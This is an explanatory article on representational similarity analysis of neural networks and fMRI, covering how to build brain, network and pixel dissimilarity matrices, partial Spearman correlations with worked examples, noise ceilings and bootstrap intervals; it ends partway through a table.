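# Controlling for pixel similarity when comparing neural networks with fMRI by representational similarity analysis

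## What is compared, and why image statistics are a rival explanation

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems respond to the same set of images. Usually one is a region of the human brain, scanned while people look at the images, and the other is a layer of an artificial neural network that receives the same images as input. The researcher checks whether pairs of images that evoke similar responses in the brain region also evoke similar responses in the layer. If they do, the layer counts as a better model of that region than a layer whose responses group the images differently.

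Two images with similar layout or brightness may evoke similar responses in any system that receives them, whether a visual cortex or a light meter, so a network and a brain can match simply because they receive the same images. A common safeguard is to measure how similar the images are pixel by pixel, remove whatever that similarity predicts from both the network and the brain data, and correlate what remains. How well this works depends on what is compared.

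### Voxels and units

The brain data usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygenation. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, oxygenated blood arrives faster than the tissue uses the oxygen. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022) reviews what vision experiments have revealed about this signal. It is spatially blurred. In V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, the activity evoked by a small stimulus spreads over about 3.5 mm. The signal also lags neural activity by a few seconds, according to a short review, *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. But it does track neural activity. When experimenters varied the contrast of a picture, the fMRI signal in human V1 rose in proportion to the firing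 rates recorded by electrodes in monkey V1.

The scanner divides the brain into voxels, boxes a few millimetres on a side that each hold a great many neurons. For one image and one brain region, the responses of all the region's voxels form a list of numbers called the voxel pattern. Four regions come up often in this literature. V1 and its neighbour V2, at the back of the head, respond to local features such as edges and contrast. The lateral occipital complex (LOC) and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) lie further along the same pathway and respond to whole objects.

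A neural network for vision is a stack of layers, each made of many units. Each unit in the first layer computes one number, its activation, from the pixels, and each unit in a later layer computes its activation from the outputs of the layer before. A layer's activations for one image form a list, much as the voxels' responses do. Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the last layer's output reliably identifies the object in the picture. An untrained network has the same architecture but keeps its random initial weights.

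The two lists for each image can't be compared directly, because the entries in one don't correspond to the entries in the other. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a tutorial by Bossio, Butkus and van den Bosch, uses 90 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large fMRI collection. For one of the participants, V1 has 2,950 voxels. The first layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied object recognition network, has 46,656 units. That gives one table of 90 rows by 2,950 columns and another of 90 rows by 46,656 columns, and voxel 275 has no more to do with unit 275 than with any other unit.

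One way around this is to fit a mapping by learning, from part of the data, which weighted sum of units best predicts each voxel. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) did this for more than 600 networks and eight sets of brain recordings in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. The approach works, but it needs a lot of brain data. Of the factors they scaled up, the number of brain samples available for fitting the mapping had the largest effect on how well networks predicted the recordings. Part of such a score therefore reflects the fitting, which RSA does not require.

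### The dissimilarity matrix

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing voxel patterns only with other voxel patterns, and activations only with other activations, so that no voxel has to be matched to a unit. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how different the region's two voxel patterns are and enters the result in a table with one row and one column per image, called the dissimilarity matrix. The same procedure on the layer's activations yields a second matrix of the same size. In the tutorial by Bossio and colleagues, V1 and the AlexNet layer both yield 90 × 90 matrices, which can be compared even though V1 has 2,950 voxels and the layer has 46,656 units. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

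A popular measure of difference is the correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns. According to a guide from the MRC CBU, a brain sciences unit in Cambridge, the distance is 0 when the patterns correlate perfectly, 1 when they are uncorrelated, and 2 when they are exact opposites. The matrix has zeros on its diagonal because each image is identical to itself, and it is symmetric because the order of the two images doesn't affect their difference. Only the n(n − 1)/2 entries on one side of the diagonal therefore carry information, where n is the number of images. For 90 images, that is 4,005 entries.

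Ordering the images sensibly can make the structure of the matrix visible. In the tutorial, half of the 90 photographs contain faces. The matrix for the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, shows a two-by-two block pattern, with larger dissimilarities between face and non-face images than within either group.

You can compute a dissimilarity matrix from anything that assigns a list of numbers to each image, including sources other than a brain or a network. Kriegeskorte and Kievit include plain descriptions of the stimuli as one option. An image's raw pixel values are such a list, and the matrix computed from them is the pixel matrix.

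What remains is to compare two matrices, and most studies use the Spearman correlation for this. The researcher lists the pairs of images, ranks them from least to most dissimilar in the brain region, ranks them again in the network layer, and computes an ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tied pairs share the average of the ranks that they occupy. If pair i has rank aᵢ in the brain and bᵢ in the network, and ā and b̄ are the mean ranks, then

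ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

The resulting match score runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Because it uses ranks, the dissimilarities from fMRI and from the network need not be on the same scale. Kriegeskorte and Kievit write that rank correlation suits cases where one cannot assume a linear relationship between the two sets of dissimilarities. The score depends only on which pairs are more alike than others, so it contains no information about what makes them alike.

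### Four pictures, two explanations

For example, four photographs might show a dog and a sheep, both on grass, and a hammer and a saw, both on a white background. For each of the six possible pairs, the table gives invented but plausible dissimilarities in pixels, category (0 for the same, 1 for different), and voxel patterns from some brain region.

| Pair | Pixels | Category | Brain region |
|---|---|---|---|
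| Hammer, saw | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dog, sheep | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sheep, hammer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dog, hammer | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Dog, saw | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Sheep, saw | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 |

Suppose there are two networks. The background network responds only to the colour behind the object, so its dissimilarity matrix is the pixel column. The category network separates animals from tools and ignores the background, so its matrix is the category column. In both columns, two pairs tie for the lowest dissimilarity (rank 1.5 each) and four tie for the highest (rank 4.5 each). The brain region's ranks run from 1 to 6 down the table. The formula gives 12 / √(12 × 17.5), or about 0.83, for both networks because their ranks are the same.

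The high match score therefore doesn't show whether the network represents anything about animals and tools. It also doesn't show whether the brain region's voxels are responding to animals or to grass. Different pictures would help. If the dog and the hammer were on grass and the sheep and the saw were on white, the pixel and category columns would differ for four of the six pairs, and their correlation would drop from 1 to −0.5.

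Category and visual features are also entangled in real image sets, though less neatly than this. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) cites earlier findings that natural differences in visual features between categories correlate highly with differences in response across occipitotemporal cortex, which includes LOC and IT. He, Hung and Cheung then showed people animals and tools with comparable image statistics and still found robust category-selective responses, so visual features cannot fully explain these responses, though they probably explain a good part of them. *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties* describes an experiment with scrambled objects, which kept the visual properties of the originals but conveyed no meaning. Distinct patterns for the different categories emerged much as they did for intact images, but faded sooner.

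### Early layers, late layers and what people infer from them

The best-known result in this area concerns the order of processing stages. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, scanned 15 people while they looked at 118 colour photographs of everyday objects, each from a different category and on a natural background. They gave the same photographs to an eight-layer network they had trained on about 900,000 other images to recognise 683 kinds of object. The network's five best guesses included the right answer for 111 of the 118 photographs.

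They built a 118 × 118 dissimilarity matrix for each layer and for each position of a small disc moved across the whole cortex, then computed Spearman correlations between the layer matrices and the cortical matrices. The lower layers matched areas only within the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, where the early visual regions are. The higher layers also matched areas further forward, along both the ventral pathway towards IT and the dorsal pathway into parietal cortex. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) recounts that Güçlü and van Gerven had reported a similar order from human fMRI a year earlier. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) describes the same back-to-front gradient for people viewing scenes.

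People have drawn large conclusions from matches like these. Cichy and colleagues suggest that similar architectural principles govern the network and the brain, and that the brain's processing hierarchy results from the computational demands of categorising objects. The reasoning is that the network was trained only to name objects, yet came to resemble the visual system, so perhaps the same task shaped both.

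The control networks tested by Cichy and colleagues support this argument better in IT than in V1. In IT the trained network matched the brain better than an untrained one, but in V1 the untrained network matched better. A network with random weights has learned nothing about objects, so its match with V1 can't be evidence that learning to recognise objects produces brain-like representations. Cichy and colleagues suggest that random filters of the kind used in these networks already tend to respond to oriented edges, as V1 neurons do. That seems reasonable, and it implies that a good match with early cortex requires little more than sensitivity to simple image properties.

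The ordering itself has critics. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, object that two systems can share variance that plays no part in recognition. As a stricter test, they replaced a layer's activations with brain activity and checked whether the network could still identify the object. On three datasets, every region along the ventral pathway, including early visual areas, corresponded best to the later layers. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, predicted brain activity from network units and units from brain activity. Across 29 networks, those better at recognising images tended to show the layer-to-region order less clearly. The 2016 result may well hold for the network that Cichy and colleagues tested, but it is weaker evidence for a general law than its fame suggests.

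In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026), a simple image statistic matched V1 about as well as an untrained network did. The brain data were fMRI responses of three people to 720 object photographs from the THINGS collection. The untrained network reached a match score of 0.053 with V1, and a single luminance value for each image, which measures how bright the picture is, reached 0.054.

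Both scores are tiny on a scale that goes up to 1, but the brain data are noisy. One person's V1 matrix correlates only 0.051 on average with the mean matrix of the other two people, so brightness alone scores about as high as could be expected. But V1 probably doesn't encode brightness itself. Himmelberg and colleagues point to classic findings that neurons in early visual cortex are largely insensitive to mean luminance and respond to contrast instead. More likely, brightness correlates with something else in these photographs, perhaps the amount of blank background, which would be the four-picture problem in real data.

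### The question that the control answers

The pixel control addresses this problem. The researcher computes the pixel matrix, uses its ranks to linearly predict the ranks of the brain and network matrices, and correlates the two sets of residuals. The result is a partial Spearman correlation. Leutenegger used this procedure to control for low-level pixel similarity. It tests only whether the network matches the brain beyond what pixel similarity predicts.

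A positive partial correlation can only establish that the network and the brain region match in some way not explained by the pixel similarities in the first column of the table. Readers, and sometimes authors, tend to conclude that the two share representational structure, meaning that both group the images as they do because they respond to the same features. In the four-picture case, this would mean that both distinguish animals from tools. The correlation is compatible with that conclusion, but also with a match based on some other simple image property that the pixel matrix captures poorly, or with two systems that use different features and happen to order the image pairs similarly.

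## Building the brain, network and pixel matrices

The pixel control needs three dissimilarity matrices, one each from the brain region, the network layer and the pixels, with the same images in the same order. Building each matrix involves several choices, some of which can double or halve a match score. THINGS-720 is the set of 720 object photographs in which brightness alone matched V1 about as well as an untrained network did. It is a good example because its data are noisy enough for these choices to matter.

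### From scans to voxel patterns

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, scanned three people in twelve main sessions each. Each session had ten runs, or unbroken scans, of about seven minutes. Each run contained 72 object photographs, 10 test photographs that were repeated in every session, and 10 computer-generated pictures. Participants pressed a button when they noticed a computer-generated picture, which kept them attentive. Each picture appeared for half a second, with a four-second gap before the next. THINGS-720 comes from a single session, whose ten runs contained 720 object photographs in total. Each photograph showed a different kind of object, and each participant saw it once.

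The blood response to one picture is still under way when the next appears, so the researcher has to separate their contributions to the signal. Hebart and colleagues fitted a regression model to each voxel's time course, with a separate predictor for every picture. For each voxel, they used the best-fitting of 20 response shapes. They also shrank the estimates, because the predictors for consecutive pictures are highly correlated and an ordinary regression would overfit. This gives one number per voxel per picture.

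Such single-trial estimates are noisy, but showing each image several times and averaging the responses reduces the noise. Each participant saw the test photographs twelve times, and after averaging, up to 80% of the variance in early visual voxels was explainable. The figure for single presentations was lower and varied more between people. However, scanner time is limited, so repeating images means showing fewer of them, and the response to a familiar picture may also change through adaptation or memory. Another option is to average over the twelve different photographs of each object in the full dataset. This gives a steadier pattern for "hammer", but leaves no single picture from which to compute pixel similarity.

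The researcher also has to decide which voxels count. Hebart and colleagues located V1 and V2 by mapping which part of the visual field each voxel responds to, and LOC with separate scans of faces, body parts, scenes, words and objects. Within a region, one can keep every voxel or only those that respond consistently. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, measured consistency on the test photographs by splitting the twelve presentations into two sets of six and correlating the two averages, for all 462 possible splits. In V1, 501, 518 and 286 voxels passed the threshold in the three participants. Measuring this on other photographs matters, because voxels chosen for their behaviour on the 720 could owe their selection to noise in the very data under test. For RSA, Leutenegger kept all the voxels anyway. (Researchers usually rescale each voxel's responses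 at this point too, and the choice of scale can decide which network wins.)

### The distance between two voxel patterns

The correlation distance between two voxel patterns does not depend on either pattern's mean or overall spread across voxels. If one photograph evokes the same pattern as another but uniformly stronger, the distance between the patterns is 0. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two patterns at each voxel, is greater than 0 in this case because it includes the difference in strength. Which distance is better depends on whether the network should explain how strongly a region responds.

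Correlation distance is hard to interpret when responses are weak. Two photographs that barely affect a region evoke mostly noise. Noise patterns are roughly uncorrelated, so the distance between them is about 1, the same as for two photographs that evoke strong but unrelated patterns.

Noise also inflates distances. Suppose that xᵢ and xⱼ are the true patterns for two images, x̂ᵢ and x̂ⱼ are the measured ones, P is the number of voxels, σ² is the noise variance in each voxel, and c is the covariance between the noise in the two measurements. On average, the squared Euclidean distance is then

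‖x̂ᵢ − x̂ⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 2P(σ² − c).

If the last term is the same for every pair, it does little harm, since adding a constant doesn't change the expected order of the distances and the match score uses only ranks. It can distort the order when some pairs share noise and others don't. For example, two pairs of images might both have a true squared distance of 100 in a region of 500 voxels with a noise variance of 1 per voxel. If the noise is unrelated within the first pair, its measured squared distance averages 1,100. If the noise correlates at 0.1 within the second pair, its measured squared distance averages 1,000, and the region appears to treat those two images as more alike.

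Cross-validation removes this bias. The researcher takes two independent sets of measurements, computes the difference between the two images' patterns in each set, multiplies the two differences voxel by voxel and adds up the products. The noise in one set is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it cancels on average. Two images with identical true patterns get an average distance of 0, so some individual estimates must be negative. According to *Representational models*, the usual version is the crossnobis distance, which first corrects for noise that neighbouring voxels share. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* applied it to fMRI responses to 30 scene categories, using different scanner runs as the independent sets.

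This is probably the best option, but it requires at least two separate measurements of every image. THINGS-720 has only one per image, so Leutenegger used the correlation distance.

None of these distances is hard to compute. The open-source Python package rsatoolbox computes the dissimilarity matrix from a table of responses, with a choice of distances that includes crossnobis. It also compares matrices and estimates the uncertainty of the result. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) released an earlier Matlab package that does much of the same, with simulated and real examples.

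### Pairs from the same scanner run

In THINGS-720, the most likely source of shared noise is the run. The scanner signal drifts over minutes, so two photographs from the same run share some noise. In a single participant, this would only make the matrix noisier. But two of the three participants saw the 720 photographs in the same order, so their matrices may have similar values for same-run pairs for reasons unrelated to the photographs.

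Leutenegger found clear signs of this. In LOC, the matrices of those two participants correlated at 0.062 over all pairs, but at 0.023 over pairs from different runs. The third participant saw the photographs in another order, and that participant's matrix correlated with the first's at about 0.008 over both sets of pairs. So more than half of the apparent agreement between the first two participants came from the timing of the experiment.

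The remedy is to drop every pair whose two photographs appeared in the same run for any participant. The 720 photographs form 720 × 719 / 2 = 258,840 pairs. Ten runs of 72 photographs contain 25,560 same-run pairs. The third participant's runs grouped the photographs differently, which nearly doubles the number of pairs to drop. That leaves 210,205 pairs, or 81%.

Within a run, photographs shown close together tended to have larger dissimilarities than those shown further apart, and in LOC and IT the patterns for immediate neighbours were on average slightly anticorrelated. Leutenegger did not test why, but suspects overlapping blood responses, because a regression that assigns too much signal to one picture assigns too little to the next. Excluding pairs from the same run removes the problem whatever its cause.

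Excluding same-run pairs may not remove every effect of presentation order. Leutenegger reports in the follow-up that the second participant's V1 dissimilarities correlated at 0.139 with how far apart the photographs were in the presentation sequence, while the other two participants showed almost no such relation. This seems harmless for comparing networks. Their match scores changed by at most 0.002 when same-run pairs were excluded, because a network has no scanner runs and its matrix can't share their noise. But it distorts the agreement between people, which the noise ceiling depends on.

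### Choosing a layer and pooling it

Leutenegger's network is small, with three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image and produces one map per filter, showing where that filter responded. A unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

Researchers can choose in advance which layer to compare with a brain region such as V1, reasoning that early layers should correspond to early visual regions. Leutenegger did this, assigning the first layer to V1 and V2, the third to LOC and the first fully connected layer to IT. Researchers can also try every layer and report the best one.

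The choice of layer made a large difference for the untrained network, whose match score with V1 was 0.053 in its first layer and 0.102 in its first fully connected layer. The network trained by backpropagation, the standard method, matched V1 best in its first layer, at 0.022. Using each network's best layer instead of always using the first therefore widens the untrained network's lead from 0.031 to 0.080.

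Leutenegger argues that best-layer scores can mislead when layers differ in size, and prefers the fixed assignment. The best of several noisy scores is also too high on average, which favors networks with more layers. Choosing the layer on one set of images and scoring it on another would avoid this bias. But if a supposedly late layer matches V1 twice as well as the first layer does, the fixed assignment is also open to doubt, at least for this network. Sexton and Love's finding that every region corresponded best to later layers adds to that doubt. Reporting the score for every layer, as Cichy and colleagues did, at least lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of layer.

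The first convolutional layer of this network has 32 maps. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, each map has 112 × 112 positions, which makes 401,408 numbers per image. A common shortcut is global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean, leaving 32 numbers. These show how strongly each filter responded over the whole image but not where it responded, so a hammer on the left of the picture gives almost the same numbers as the same hammer on the right.

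Global average pooling discards position, which is odd in a comparison with V1. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, point out that a V1 voxel averages neurons that respond to nearly the same spot in the visual field but prefer different edge orientations. The voxel pattern therefore preserves the location of contrast in an image better than the orientation of the edges. Global average pooling does roughly the opposite, since it averages over positions but keeps the filters separate, including any that prefer different orientations.

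They use eight discs that contain bars at different places and orientations to illustrate how far averaging can distort a matrix. In this deliberately extreme case, the discs that differ most in their neuronal responses are among the most similar in their voxel responses. They address this by simulating the measurement, averaging small neighbourhoods of a layer into artificial voxels before computing the distances.

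Pooling to a coarse grid is a simpler compromise. A 4 × 4 grid leaves 16 averages per map, or 512 numbers for this layer, and keeps the rough layout. In the follow-up, Leutenegger tried several grids with a fitted mapping from units to voxels. For the trained network, the typical correlation between predicted and measured V1 responses rose from 0.064 with global averages to 0.088 with an 8 × 8 grid. Shuffling the grid cells differently for each image lowered the prediction scores in all three participants. These results suggest that the layout is relevant to V1 and that global averages lose it, although they are not match scores.

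### The pixel matrix

To build the pixel matrix, Leutenegger resized each photograph so that its shorter edge had 224 pixels, cropped the centre to a square, and put the red, green and blue values of every pixel into one list of 150,528 numbers. The dissimilarity of two photographs is the correlation distance between their lists.

The images used for the pixel matrix should be resized and cropped in the same way as the network's inputs. Otherwise the matrix partly reflects margins that the network never received. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, notes that scaling the shorter edge and then cropping keeps the same part of the photograph at every resolution.

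A matrix built like this compares each pixel in one image with the pixel at the same position in the other. It is therefore sensitive to where objects are, so two photographs of the same dog at opposite edges of the frame may come out as quite different. It is also sensitive to the background, which often fills more of a photograph than the object does. That is why the two tools on white, and the two animals on grass, counted as similar in the four-picture example.

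But the correlation distance ignores the overall brightness and contrast of an image. For example, a picture might have four grey pixels in a row with the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its mean brightness is 0.5. The table compares three other pictures with it.

| Picture | Pixels | Mean brightness | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
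| Brighter, with half the contrast | 0.45, 0.45, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stripes | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Mirror image | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.60 |

In this matrix, the brighter picture counts as identical to the original, while the mirror image counts as different as possible, even though it has exactly the same brightness and contrast as the original. Controlling for this matrix controls for layout but not directly for brightness, which needs its own matrix.

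Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Using unsupervised capsule neural network reveal spatial representations in the human brain*, used a different method to compare displays of yellow circles whose positions people had to remember. They shrank each display to 30 × 30 pixels, flattened it to 2,700 values and took Euclidean distances. At this resolution, a small shift of a circle changes the values less abruptly than it would at full size. Euclidean distance also reflects differences in the number of circles, because more circles make a brighter display. For THINGS photographs, the same method would give a matrix that mixes layout with brightness. Papers that report controlling for pixel similarity can therefore be controlling for different things.

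However it is computed, a pixel matrix depends on the layout of the images, while a matrix from a globally pooled network layer hardly does. The two matrices may therefore have little in common even if the layer responds only to simple image properties.

### How high a match score can go

The brain matrix contains measurement noise, unlike the network and pixel matrices, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The noise ceiling estimates the score such a model would get. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) describes two bounds for it. The upper bound is the score of the matrix that best fits all the participants. No model can score higher, but this bound is too high because the matrix is fitted partly to noise. For the lower bound, the researcher leaves out one participant, finds the matrix that best fits the others and tests it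 on the participant left out.

With match scores, this means averaging people's matrices. For the lower bound, Leutenegger correlated each person's matrix with the mean of the other two and averaged the three results. For the upper bound, the mean includes the person's own matrix. The table lists both bounds for THINGS-720.

| Region | Lower bound, all pairs | Lower bound, different runs only | Upper bound, different runs only |
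|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.572 |
| V2 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.563 |
| LOC | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.558 |
| IT | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.556 |

Dropping same-run pairs lowers the bound by 10% in V1 and by nearly half in LOC. With all pairs included, the LOC data would appear about as reliable as the V2 data.

The upper bounds are much higher, but this is almost entirely an artefact, because each person's own matrix makes up a third of the mean it is compared with. Three unrelated, equally variable matrices of pure noise would each still correlate with their mean at 1/√3, or about 0.58. When Leutenegger shuffled the image labels separately for each participant, which destroys real agreement, the upper bound in V1 was still 0.548, against 0.572 for the real data. The lower bound fell to 0.000, as expected.

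With n participants, the figure for pure noise is 1/√n. It is still 0.35 for the eight participants in NSD, but drops to 0.09 for the 129 in Wang and colleagues' study. With three participants, only the lower bound is useful.

A model can score above the lower bound, because the bound is the score of a prediction from two other people's noisy matrices and a model can be free of noise. The untrained network's fully connected layer did so in V1, with 0.102. If the three V1 matrices were one shared matrix plus equal amounts of independent noise, a lower bound of 0.051 would imply that a perfect copy of the shared matrix scores about 0.19. The assumption is rough, since the third participant's data look weaker than the others'. But it suggests that brightness, at 0.054, leaves more of V1's shared structure unexplained than a comparison with the lower bound implies.

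Each photograph appeared only once here, so a bound can't be based on one person's repeated measurements. NSD has repeats, and its data are much more reliable. On the 515 scenes that all eight participants saw three times, Leutenegger found a lower bound in V1 of 0.269 for single presentations and 0.516 for averages of three. Averaging repeats can't explain why even the single-presentation bound is higher than the 0.051 of THINGS-720, where the responses are also single. NSD's stronger scanner, its use of whole scenes and its seven other participants to average over could each contribute to this gap.

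## Computing the partial correlation and its uncertainty

The pixel control reduces the brain, network and pixel matrices to a single number, the partial Spearman correlation, using arithmetic short enough to do by hand. Estimating the uncertainty of that number is harder, because a few hundred images yield hundreds of thousands of pairs, which are easy to mistake for independent observations.

### From three matrices to one number

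The researcher lists the image pairs in the same order for all three matrices and ranks the values in each list, as for a match score. Any pairs to be excluded, such as those from the same scanner run, must be removed before ranking, because a pair's rank depends on the other pairs in the list. The ranks are x for the network, y for the brain region and z for the pixels.

A linear regression then predicts x from z. Each pair's residual is its actual network rank minus the predicted one. A second regression does the same for y. The partial Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals, which are not ranked again. A planning document for the follow-up called the result the Spearman correlation of the residuals, but Leutenegger notes that the analysis computed the Pearson correlation.

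Anyone who already has the three ordinary correlations can skip the regressions. Rescale all three lists of ranks to mean 0 and variance 1. The best-fitting line for the network then has slope r_xz, the correlation between network and pixel ranks, so a pair's residual is x − r_xz z. For the brain it is y − r_yz z. The average product of the two residuals is

r_xy − r_xz r_yz − r_xz r_yz + r_xz r_yz = r_xy − r_xz r_yz.

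The variances of the residuals are 1 − r_xz² and 1 − r_yz². Dividing the average product by the square roots of both gives

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

The numerator is the observed match score minus r_xz r_yz, the match score expected if the network and the brain were related only through their linear relations to the pixel ranks.

### Six pairs by hand

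Four images, A to D, form six pairs. The table gives invented ranks for the network and the brain region, and two alternative lists of pixel ranks, P and Q.

| Pair | Network | Brain | Pixels P | Pixels Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AC | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AD | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| BC | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| BD | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| CD | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Every column has a mean of 3.5, and its squared deviations from that mean add up to 17.5. The products of the network's and the brain's deviations are 3.75, 1.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 3.75, which add up to 11.5. The match score is therefore 11.5 / 17.5, or 0.657.

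With pixel list P, the products for the network are 3.75, 3.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 6.25, and those for the brain are 6.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 3.75 and 3.75. Both sets add up to 15.5, so both correlations with the pixels are 15.5 / 17.5, or 0.886. The formula gives

(0.657 − 0.886 × 0.886) / (1 − 0.886²) = −0.127 / 0.216 = −0.59.

Regressing the network and fMRI ranks on the pixel ranks and then correlating the residuals gives the same partial correlation. Both regression lines have a slope of 0.886. For pair AB, the predicted network rank is 3.5 + 0.886 × (1 − 3.5) = 1.286. The actual rank is 2, so the residual is 0.714.

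| Pair | Network residual | Brain residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.714 | −0.286 | −0.204 |
| AC | −1.171 | 0.829 | −0.971 |
| AD | −0.057 | −1.057 | 0.060 |
| BC | 1.057 | 0.057 | 0.060 |
| BD | −0.829 | 1.171 | −0.971 |
| CD | 0.286 | −0.714 | −0.204 |

The products of the paired residuals add up to −2.23, and the squared residuals in each set add up to 3.77, so the correlation is −2.23 / 3.77 = −0.59. Ranking the residuals again before correlating them would have given −0.37.

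The partial correlation is negative, even though the match score is 0.66, because pixel similarity predicts both systems so well that it alone would lead us to expect a match score of 0.78. When the network treats two images as more different than their pixels suggest, this brain region tends to treat them as less different.

With pixel list Q and the same network and brain data as before, the products for the network are 0.75, 6.25, −0.75, −2.25, 1.25 and 1.25, and those for the brain are 1.25, 1.25, −2.25, −0.75, 6.25 and 0.75. Both sets add up to 6.5, so the network and the brain each have a correlation of 0.371 with the pixel list. The partial correlation is (0.657 − 0.138) / (1 − 0.138) = 0.519 / 0.862 = 0.60, only slightly below the original match score of 0.657.

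### One-sided and multiple controls

Some researchers remove the covariate from one side only. The result is a semi-partial correlation, which *Language structure is influenced by the number of speakers*, a study of languages, computes from rank residuals in the same way. If the pixel ranks come out of the network but stay in the brain data, the formula loses one term:

semi-partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √(1 − r_xz²).

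In the example, this gives −0.27 with pixel list P and 0.56 with Q. The semi-partial correlation is never further from zero than the partial correlation. Its square is the share of the variance in the brain ranks that the network explains on top of the pixels, so it suits asking how much the network adds. For noisy fMRI data, the choice between the two hardly matters. If the pixel matrix correlates with the brain matrix at less than 0.1, the missing term changes the result by at most about half a percent.

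To control for several matrices at once, say one for pixels and one for brightness, the researcher regresses the network and brain ranks on all of them together and correlates the residuals as before. Two shortcuts appear in genetics papers. *Global target mRNA specification and regulation by the RNA-binding protein ZFP36* describes applying the partial correlation formula repeatedly, adding one covariate each time. *The link between adjacent codon pairs and mRNA stability* inverts the covariance matrix of all the ranked variables. If d_xy, d_xx and d_yy are the entries of the inverse for the network (x) and the brain (y), the partial correlation is −d_xy / √(d_xx d_yy).

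Controlling for two matrices separately does not show what controlling for them jointly would give. In the example, the partial correlation is −0.59 when controlling for P alone, 0.60 when controlling for Q alone, and −0.625 when controlling for both.

### Each person's matrix or the average

With several participants, one can compute the correlation for each person and average the results, or average everyone's brain matrices first and compute one correlation. Averaging the matrices usually gives a higher correlation because it cancels some of the noise. For the untrained network in V1, *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports 0.053 from the three participants' separate matrices and 0.077 from their average.

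Both figures are valid, but they are not interchangeable. The lower noise bound for V1, 0.051, is an average of single-participant scores, so the 0.077 shouldn't be compared with it. Separate scores also show whether a result holds for every participant or comes from just one, which can't be seen from an averaged matrix.

The same choice comes up for the network when there are several copies of it with different random starting weights. In the first version of the study, the untrained network scored 0.076 when Leutenegger averaged the scores of five such copies, and 0.078 when the averaging was done before scoring. The difference is trivial, but it can confuse a reader who compares an ordinary score with a partial one and finds that their baselines differ.

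### Why pairs are the wrong unit

In the six-pair example, the three pairs containing image A have the lowest dissimilarity ranks in both the network and the brain region. The score of 0.66 therefore depends mostly on A's resemblance to the other three images, and treating the six pairs as independent observations would count that resemblance several times.

Real data have the same problem on a larger scale. Each photograph in THINGS-720 belongs to 719 pairs. If a participant blinked while one photograph was on the screen, all 719 of its dissimilarities change together. A method that treats the 258,840 pairs as independent observations will greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

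Bootstrapping is the usual way to obtain an interval. The researcher draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the scores. A stimulus bootstrap resamples the images, so each new sample has 720 images, with some repeated and others left out, and the pairs are formed from those images. For a partial correlation, the researcher must also repeat the ranking and the regressions in every sample.

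An image drawn twice also forms a pair with itself. Its dissimilarity is zero in the brain, network and pixel matrices alike, so these pairs would create spurious agreement. Schütt and colleagues exclude them, as does Leutenegger. With n images, about one pair in n is a self-pair. I roughly calculate that keeping them would add around 3/n to the match score of two unrelated matrices, which is 0.03 for 90 images and 0.004 for 720. The scores in question are around 0.05.

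### Two intervals for one network

The first version of Leutenegger's study resampled pairs of images, and listed this as a limitation because it may underestimate uncertainty. The revised version resamples individual images. The table shows how the untrained network's score in visual area V1 changed.

| Version | Brain matrix | Pairs included | Unit resampled | Match score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
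| First published | Average of three people | All | Pairs | 0.076 | 0.072 to 0.080 |
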